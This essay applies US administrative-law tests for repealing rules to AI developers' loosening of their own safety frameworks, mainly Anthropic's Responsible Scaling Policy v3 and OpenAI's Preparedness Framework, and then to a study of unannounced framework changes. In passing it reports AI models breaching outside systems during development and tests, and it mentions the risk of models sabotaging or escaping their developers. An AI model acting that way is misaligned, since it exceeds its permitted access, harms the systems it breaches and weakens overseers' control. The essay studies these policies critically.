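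Farber's objections to skipping public comment are more damaging. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip comment when it is only stating its view of the law, but he saw no such exemption when the agency issues a binding repeal based on that view. Comments can also show who has relied on a rule. Even if the law requires repeal, the agency can look for ways to protect those people, and courts sometimes keep a precedent they think is wrong because people have relied on it. The Harvard programme adds that an agency with a new reading of a statute often still has choices, such as repealing only part of the rule, and must explain its choice.

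### Repeal without comment in the courts

Agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists count cited in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026). They rarely relied on the theory that the old rule was unlawful. The court rulings of 2026 therefore mostly concern other shortcuts, and they reach different conclusions.

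The ruling most helpful to Clark is the D.C. Circuit's in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The challengers argued that an agency had not adequately explained a change of position. The court rejected that argument because it agreed with the agency's new reading of the law, which left the agency no discretion. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that the same reasoning may not apply where a new reading leaves the agency even a little discretion.

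An agency can also benefit from skipping advance comment even if no court rules that it was allowed to. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed new emission standards for iron and steel plants through an interim rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. Environmental groups sued. EPA issued a final version in December, and in July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. The judges wrote that they could no longer offer any meaningful relief, even if EPA had lacked good cause to skip advance comment. The plants had their extension for about five months before EPA finished the comment process, and no court decided whether the interim rule was lawful.

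The D.C. Circuit was less accommodating when EPA asked it to strike down one of the agency's own rules. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit on fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under President Trump, the agency first planned to replace the limit through a new rulemaking, then in November 2025 asked the court to remove it. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, reports that the court refused in June 2026 and unanimously upheld the stricter limit. EPA had argued that it could not tighten the limit ahead of the regular five-year cycle without a complete review of the science. The judges disagreed because this requirement would prevent the agency from responding promptly to new research.

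In January 2026 the same court had denied a similar request about drinking-water limits on several PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, because the judges did not think EPA's case was clear enough to decide without full argument. JD Supra's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* explains that a court order striking down the limits would have avoided the ban on weakening drinking-water rules, because the law would then treat the limits as if they had never existed.

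Agencies that tighten rules without taking public comment run the same risk. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states that had challenged the Biden administration's standards for home cooking appliances, including gas stoves. The Department of Energy had issued those standards without first giving the public notice or a chance to comment.

### Laws that make loosening easier

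Congress gave loosening one small advantage in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a rule that relieves a restriction take effect without the usual thirty-day wait. The exception affects only when a rule starts. Clark urged agencies to use it wherever they can. It makes sense for a factory owner, who needs time to install ventilation but not to stop using it, though workers who now have to buy their own masks might want the thirty days.

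The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule goes much further. A backfit is a change to an existing plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended requirement, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one. According to eCFR's *Backfitting*, which reproduces the text in force in July 2026, before the Commission imposes a backfit it must usually show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. It considers factors including the risk to the public of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

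Suppose the Commission wants every existing plant to add a second backup pump. If the pump would reduce an already small risk only slightly, the Commission can't require it under this test, however cheap it is. If it would reduce the risk a great deal, the Commission must still show that the benefit justifies the cost. Relaxing a requirement faces no equivalent test, because it doesn't force plants to change anything.

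The test does not apply if a plant needs the pump to provide "adequate protection" to the public. The Commission must then require the pump and may not weigh its cost, except when choosing between ways of achieving that protection. The Commission can also skip the test when it redefines what counts as adequate, or when a plant has broken its licence, the rules or its own written commitments. In an emergency, it can act first and write up its reasons later. So the burden on tightening applies only above a minimum that the Commission defines.

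The same regulator's rules on emergency plans make loosening harder, because an operator needs permission to make a plan less effective. Together, the two sets of rules mainly protect existing arrangements. A company that builds a reactor has spent heavily on a design that met the requirements of the time, and the backfit test generally starts to protect it when it receives a construction permit or licence. This is a reason to respect the company's reliance on the old rules, but it doesn't support lighter scrutiny for loosening a rule that nobody has built anything around. The balance may change soon, because President Trump ordered the Commission in May 2025 to overhaul its rules, and officials were working to a deadline of November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

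### Pierce's warning

Pierce warns that the Supreme Court could adopt Rehnquist's position. Its six Republican-appointed justices say they follow the text of statutes closely, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency only to give notice, allow comment and concisely state a rule's basis and purpose. As an appeals judge in 2008, Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the well-established duty to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule was inconsistent with that text. Pierce thinks Kavanaugh could have made the same criticism of *State Farm*, and as a justice he is now free to do so.

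Textualists can also argue from the history of the phrase "arbitrary and capricious." When Congress passed the Act in 1946, the Court had most recently applied such a test in *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935). The justices upheld an agency that had made no findings and given no explanation, because its lawyer could suggest a plausible reason for what it did. Under that approach, the carmakers' arguments in court about fitting airbags in small cars might have saved the 1981 repeal.

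Pierce argues against such a change because he thinks the United States could do well under policies of the left or of the right, but not if each new president can reverse everything the last one did. To show how fast positions now change, he cites research finding that the government used to switch sides in its Supreme Court arguments about once every two years, but has recently done so as often as 20 times in three years. He thinks making presidents support big changes with reasons and evidence would slow this down. He would also apply the duty to presidents personally, because the Court has held that the Act doesn't cover them and President Trump has taken many major actions himself.

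A textualist could reply that Congress should deal with these consequences. The Court has also shown little sign of abandoning the duty, which it called important in 2024 and relied on in *Wages and White Lion* the next year. Pierce's argument for stability doesn't favour strict safety rules in particular, since stability would also slow a president who wanted to tighten them.

But Pierce doubts that a weaker test would help both sides equally. Republican presidents could deregulate more quickly, while he expects the mostly Republican-appointed judges of the Fifth Circuit to keep blocking significant new regulations from Democratic presidents. That court issued fourteen injunctions against the Biden administration's initiatives. If he is right, loosening could become easier than tightening in practice, even with the same formal test for both.

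## How the four views judge safety commitments that AI developers have loosened

No court reviews a company's decision to relax its own safety framework, but outsiders can still ask the judges' questions about what the company publishes. Two developers provide good cases. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out the conditions under which it could lower its safeguards because of a rival. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a promise to stop training or releasing models that it couldn't make safe enough.

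### What Anthropic promised before and after

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched increasingly capable models with increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the central passage, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level its models had reached. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an essay by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company also described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

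The first version of Anthropic's policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

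Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that those models won't cause a catastrophe. It says they should also probably meet SL4, a security level that the research organisation RAND designed to stop states from stealing a model. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

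Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic would then match their safeguards before going ahead.

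Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which it introduced in May 2025 mainly against people with modest skills who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It also added three things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic will grade its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments.
- Every three to six months, a Risk Report will assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.
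- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

### Acknowledgement and good reasons

Scalia's test requires that Anthropic knew it was changing course and had good reasons for the new policy. In the policy, the company calls the new approach a change and attributes it to a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what all developers do. The announcement by Anthropic (2026) is less direct, because it never uses the word "pause". But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a separate post that the move away from implied promises to pause was its biggest change. That is enough acknowledgement, since an agency can satisfy the test in a sentence or two.

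Anthropic gave three reasons. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

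The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The third was that a single company might not be able to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the security level above SL4, is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

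These are serious reasons, though the evidence for the third doesn't quite fit. It concerns whether SL5 is achievable, but according to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic turned from a commitment into a recommendation was SL4, which could be achievable even if SL5 isn't.

A court following *State Farm* would also ask whether Anthropic had considered alternatives. Anthropic openly rejected one, defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. But it did not discuss keeping the promise along with the exception for reckless rivals. That option was already in the policy, much as airbags were in the rule that NHTSA repealed, and it covered the situation Anthropic feared. Anthropic overlooked the exception when it described its old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier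 AI developers would do the same".

Williams and Freund give a good reason not to rely on the exception. Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But under *State Farm*, the body that makes a change has to give the reason itself. Anthropic's change would probably pass Scalia's test, although a demanding judge might send it back because Anthropic didn't address the alternative.

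Scalia's test would also require a fuller explanation if people had seriously relied on the old policy. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look more "ironclad" than they were, and called this poor judgment. He also wrote that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

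Anthropic can reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. After *Wages and White Lion*, a court might well decide that such a document has too many qualifications to rely on. That would be harsh on someone who took a job because of the promise, especially since Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment. The announcement does not mention people who joined for that reason.

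### Whether Anthropic answered its original reasons

Breyer would have liked much about Anthropic's announcement, in which the company reviews an old policy more frankly than most agencies do. It describes what it hoped for in 2023 and says which of those hopes came true.

| What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards | It did, including better programs for blocking dangerous requests and answers |
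| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months, and the ideas informed laws in California, New York and the EU |
| Crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger | This mostly failed, because the test results were ambiguous |
| Governments would help with safeguards that one company can't manage alone | They had moved slowly, with little progress at the US federal level |

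The two failures explain why Anthropic no longer expects to meet the highest standards alone. But by Anthropic's own account, the first success came about because staff had to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. The roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure, but missing one of its goals doesn't stop a launch, and Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will push the company as hard. Anthropic explained why it wanted more realistic commitments, but not why public goals would work as well as requirements.

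The ambiguous tests also justify less than Anthropic concluded from them. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. That was burdensome, but it gave the company a way to handle the uncertainty. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has a reason to redesign its tests, but much less reason to drop what it promised to do if the model clearly is dangerous.

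The timing makes this gap more important. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't avoiding the subject, but Breyer would have wanted it to say why the lower threshold no longer mattered.

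Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new version, though they suggest the company may now consider such a catastrophe unlikely. The revision therefore passes Breyer's test on the main promise, though the case is weaker on the pressure on staff, and it fails on some details.

### Whether protection would fall

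The view that loosening needs more justification than tightening raises the harder question of whether the new policy would protect people as well as the old one. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It weakened only its commitment to add stronger ones later.

It matters that a commitment had not yet taken effect when the developer loosened it, but that doesn't settle how strictly to judge the change. NHTSA repealed the airbag requirement before it took effect, and the Second Circuit applied the ban on weakening appliance standards before any manufacturer had to comply. A promise about more dangerous models protects people most when those models arrive, so dropping it beforehand can still leave them much less safe.

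Some of the additions could reduce risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as one of the company's own arguments. If smaller consequences make its staff more candid about danger, outsiders may learn of a problem sooner. Risk Reports also cover some models that the public can't use, and such models can be dangerous too. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with rivals in a report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it.

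But publishing a risk doesn't reduce it. Williams and Freund expect that a pause would alarm governments and the public far more than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. When Anthropic published version 3.0, none of its models required outside review.

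A nuclear operator in Anthropic's position would have had to analyse whether its revised plan was less effective and, if it was, ask the regulator for permission. Anthropic's announcement does not compare how much protection the two versions give. Anthropic's board approved the change, and the company had no outside regulator to ask. On this view, Anthropic did not justify dropping the promise. It argued that pausing on its own might make the world less safe, but it did not show that its new measures would make up for the lost protection.

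### The case for making this change easily

Someone who thinks loosening should be easier than tightening would readily approve version 3.0. DeLong wanted agencies to repeal any rule they would not adopt today. Anthropic wrote its policy expecting governments to help by the time the strictest safeguards became necessary. That help didn't come, so by DeLong's reasoning Anthropic didn't need to reopen every other question about the policy. Anthropic also had two and a half years of experience that it lacked in 2023, which fits Clark's point that agencies learn the costs of a rule only after they adopt it.

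However, DeLong's argument depends on what replaces a rule when it is removed. He relied mainly on markets, the common law and voluntary standards, and Anthropic's policy was itself a voluntary standard. Customers can punish a developer for a bad product, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The argument from liberty is also weak here, because nobody forced Anthropic to make the promise.

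### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI wrote its conditions for loosening in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks whether its models could help cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing dangers and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

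Section 4.3 deals with a rival that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back this up.

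The duty to acknowledge the adjustment is also part of Scalia's test. The other two conditions fit the view that loosening needs special justification. They particularly resemble the Clean Water Act's rule on pollution permits, because OpenAI stated in advance the only reason it would accept and set a minimum.

The difference is that OpenAI's minimum depends on its rivals' safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own to nearly that level and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk may not prevent this, because the rival has already raised that risk and OpenAI only has to avoid adding to it meaningfully.

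The clause is better designed than critics of racing might expect, in that it doesn't by itself start an endless race to the bottom. Suppose two careful developers both adopt it, and a third releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Each careful developer may lower its safeguards towards the third's level, but neither can use the other's reduction to justify going below that level. However, the least careful developer still sets the minimum for everyone else.

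OpenAI can also let rivals' behaviour influence its decisions about safeguards without invoking section 4.3 or making the public acknowledgement that the section requires. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it considers how much risk other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group or act without it, although the board may reverse the decision.

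The table compares how Anthropic and OpenAI let rivals affect their safeguards.

| | Anthropic, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strong safeguards for dangerous models | Existing safeguards and public goals | Strong safeguards for dangerous models |
| What rivals must do to change it | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Fall clearly behind, or all show that the risk is contained | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
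| Result | Anthropic may do less | Anthropic must do more or delay | OpenAI may do less |
| Main limit | Anthropic's added risk must be small | Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about rivals | OpenAI must stay above the rival |

Anthropic reversed the burden of proof, so it now needs evidence about rivals before it must hold back, rather than before it can relax. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so this evidence will often be unavailable. OpenAI kept the burden on loosening, so on paper its policy is more protective than Anthropic's on this point.

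### Whether a rival's conduct is a good reason

Both companies rely on the idea that a safeguard may achieve little if competitors don't have it. The strength of that idea depends on the danger. For example, if a freely available model already gives good instructions for making a weapon, blocking them in an equally capable model won't stop a determined attacker.

But a company's own accidents are no less harmful because a rival is careless. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic later found its own models had breached real systems during tests. Each developer's models added to the danger, so a rival's weak safeguards are a poor reason to relax controls on a model that might escape or sabotage its developer's work.

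Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those who paused will lose the ability to do useful safety research. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the argument depends on a forecast. It also depends on rivals continuing whatever Anthropic does. Yet when Anthropic announced version 3.0, it credited its original 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. If that is right, loosening the policy in 2026 could influence competitors too. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency, and Mowshowitz expects it to leave them less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

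Six months later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It also put its largest planned run of that training on hold. It acknowledged great costs and delays. A leading developer can therefore slow down for a short time without waiting for its rivals, though a two-week pause is little evidence of whether it could survive one lasting a year.

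A competitor's conduct is a good reason for shareholders to favor loosening a safeguard, because they lose money when customers leave. For the public, it is a good reason only if the company's safeguards would achieve little alone, or if keeping that company at the front makes a catastrophe less likely. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. For a government, the same facts are a reason to impose the safeguard on every developer. Williams and Freund draw this conclusion and say that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation. Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation if it relied on the exception. Under version 3.0, it has to report what it did to encourage regulation if it relies on comparisons with rivals when the overall risk is high.

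### How a company's promise differs from an agency's rule

A safety agency can't usually give this reason, because its rules bind every company in the industry. It also can't change its goal. NHTSA had to defend its repeal against a statute that put safety first, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its goal along with its commitments. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level. In version 3.0 it aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. Releasing a dangerous model might be right under the new aim. An outsider testing the change has to choose between the two aims, and Breyer's view suggests using the old one.

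Anthropic also had a financial incentive that NHTSA's officials lacked. They did not sell cars, but a developer that pauses loses sales to its competitors. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted for money, since a company with good motives could have reached the same decision. But its position is similar to that of the drug maker that would profit from removing a warning and so needs the FDA's approval first.

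Anthropic also made its promise freely, so it can fairly say that it should not be worse off than a rival that never made one. But people can hold a company to a promise in a way that they can't hold an agency to a policy, since an agency that explains a change well has done its duty. Mowshowitz thinks that a company can be right to break a promise and still have to answer for breaking it, and Habryka, who called the old policy unworkable, agrees. Anthropic also gained from the promise. Thomas accepts that it helped somewhat with recruitment, while others argue that it weakened calls for regulation.

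This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two assessments. Williams and Freund started out rather negative and became more positive after studying the new measures. In their view, a company that can't meet its commitments can pause and fall behind, use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, though they suggest further measures that could have accompanied it, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They were also less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out.

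Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than breaking the promise quietly later. But he thinks Anthropic should stop calling its plans commitments, since it has shown that it will withdraw them under pressure. He goes too far when he writes that only statements of intent remain, because an outsider can still check whether a Risk Report appeared on time. Still, his doubts bear directly on Williams and Freund's view, because the credit they give the new measures depends on Anthropic keeping them. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic makes a long and costly pause.

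### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It accurately called this a clarification, since any company is free to pause and the sentence doesn't oblige Anthropic to. Later in April it tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

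Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) both tightens and loosens the company's disclosure rules. Anthropic must now disclose when it removes information from a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It explained that some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't fully address why the report was shared, which was partly to let employees object if the public version was misleading.

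Some revisions are neither clearly looser nor clearly stricter. In version 3.0, one threshold covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that could replace the rare experts such a team would need, for weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model now has to be more helpful to cross the threshold, but the weapon can be less deadly. Anthropic also changed the threshold for a highly capable model in July. The acceleration part of that test now requires overall progress to be accelerating, so AI tools that greatly speed up research are not enough on their own. The outside reviews and delays that depend on the threshold could therefore come later.

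Neither company has a special procedure for weakening its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews any change and makes a recommendation to the leadership. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with Californian and European rules. It must publish its reasons for any material update to that document within 30 days, whether the update strengthens or weakens it. OpenAI could therefore delete the conditions in section 4.3 by the same process it would use to strengthen them.

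Anthropic treats weakening differently in some narrower provisions. It says it will keep its safeguards against the simpler chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It will "strive to avoid" making a roadmap goal less ambitious merely because it can't meet the goal. And if it makes a lasting change to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" not to raise the risk significantly. These provisions are the closest either company comes to an anti-backsliding rule for its own plans. But the last two require only effort, and Anthropic can amend all three through its ordinary procedure.

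In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused work on Astra that lacked stricter new controls and let other work continue. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical.

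OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but in September it was still citing the 2025 version. In August it had announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training, and Axios reports that it presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. A revision can tighten some commitments and loosen others, as Anthropic's did. If OpenAI keeps a requirement to halt at the Critical level, that requirement will now apply to a model it already has.

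## Whether published reasons let outsiders see what was weakened

Scalia's test lets a body loosen a rule without proving that the new version is better, as long as it acknowledges the change. If an AI developer weakens a commitment without readers noticing, nobody outside the company can ask whether it had good reasons, or ask Breyer's question. Recent research suggests that developers leave many of their changes out of their public explanations and describe many others too vaguely for readers to tell what changed.

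### How Zhu measured silent changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven of these developers had released more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength was not.

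For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of that change. The account could be a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). Posts by individual employees did not count. The table gives an example of each answer.

| Change | What the developer told readers | Zhu's label |
|---|---|---|
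| Meta stops ruling out the release of high-risk models and allows it with strong enough safeguards (2026) | The changelog gives the old and new rules | Announced |
| Microsoft reviews its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six (2026) | It is "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI drops a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access (2025) | Nothing | Silent |

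Zhu then calculated the share of material changes that readers could not identify. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in which it dropped its promise to pause, contained 86 material changes. Zhu found that Anthropic had announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and left out 27. That is 31% left out, or 67% counting the partly announced changes.

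Anthropic explained that revision in more than 14,000 words, many of them about why it no longer made such promises alone. The explanation did not mention that Anthropic had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The old version had required a full assessment once a model's "effective compute", a measure of its training, had grown fourfold. Anthropic announced its schedule for Risk Reports but not that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. Zhu labelled that change as partly announced.

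Zhu was generous to Anthropic in some of these labels. The company had promised to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in certain security situations. Zhu counted the removal of this promise as announced because Anthropic had written that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Few readers would have guessed from those words that Anthropic had dropped its promise to delete weights.

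### What developers leave out

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers fully announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. Developers therefore did not fully announce 64% of the changes (the strict rate) and left out 30% entirely (the lenient rate).

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu left them out of both rates. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the rates would rise to 71% and 43%.

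When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework instead of by promise, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher per-promise rates matter more to someone who relied on a particular promise, such as an outside researcher whom OpenAI had offered access.

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and 230 of them (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the share is still 70% without those cases. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments that developers added, so they don't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. With the additions included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes.

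On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) counted as silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). This gap would be a good reason to scrutinise loosening more closely, but it is the least secure of the main results. On the lenient measure the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Developers omitted weakenings and strengthenings altogether at about the same rate, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention.

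The gap also comes largely from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings in its accounts of two revisions. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

One of the thresholds Google DeepMind weakened was for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold referred to progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with a doubling as an example. The new one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

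Longer accounts were not much more informative. Google DeepMind's 2026 changelog had only 358 words and the best strict rate, 48%. Accounts written as lists did slightly better than those in prose (61% against 70%), but eight revisions are too few to show that the format caused the difference.

Redlines are the exception, because they show every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the redline for the next revision, version 3.1, and found it marked all five material changes. A reader with only Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of the five on the strict measure.

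A developer can also change a framework without labeling it a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta used one to narrow the scope of its framework. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and Meta deleted the reference to matching, leaving only models that exceed them.

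### How far to trust the figures

A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. Zhu later re-examined 249 rows where new runs of the model disagreed with the existing codes. No other person coded the documents independently, and Claude models also did the reliability checks.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less about whether the developer had announced them. Agreement about announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

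Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and they moved the strict rate in the sample by only a few points, from 58% to 52% or 55%. The lenient rate fell much further, from 53% to 30%, as Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and decided that many vague mentions were specific enough to count. We can therefore be fairly confident that developers give no clear announcement of at least half of their material changes, but much less certain how many they never mention at all.

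Anthropic's framework supplied 165 of the 392 changes, so Anthropic's models helped grade their own company. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, since version 3.0 scored slightly worse than average, but independent human coders would be a better check. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusual.

Zhu adds that silence about a change does not show intent to hide it. The staff who write a changelog may think of a revision in broad themes and lose track of the individual promises that change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process "structural secrecy" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. That process would hide strengthenings as well as weakenings. Zhu thinks the gap between the two fits better with organisations that advertise what they add and say little about what they loosen. But the gap depends so heavily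 on Google DeepMind that there is little support for extending this explanation to the whole industry.

### Unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling, Murray and colleagues reached a similar view in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) by scoring the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see which edits lowered the companies' scores.

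In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to break them. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations to a statement that it may do so.

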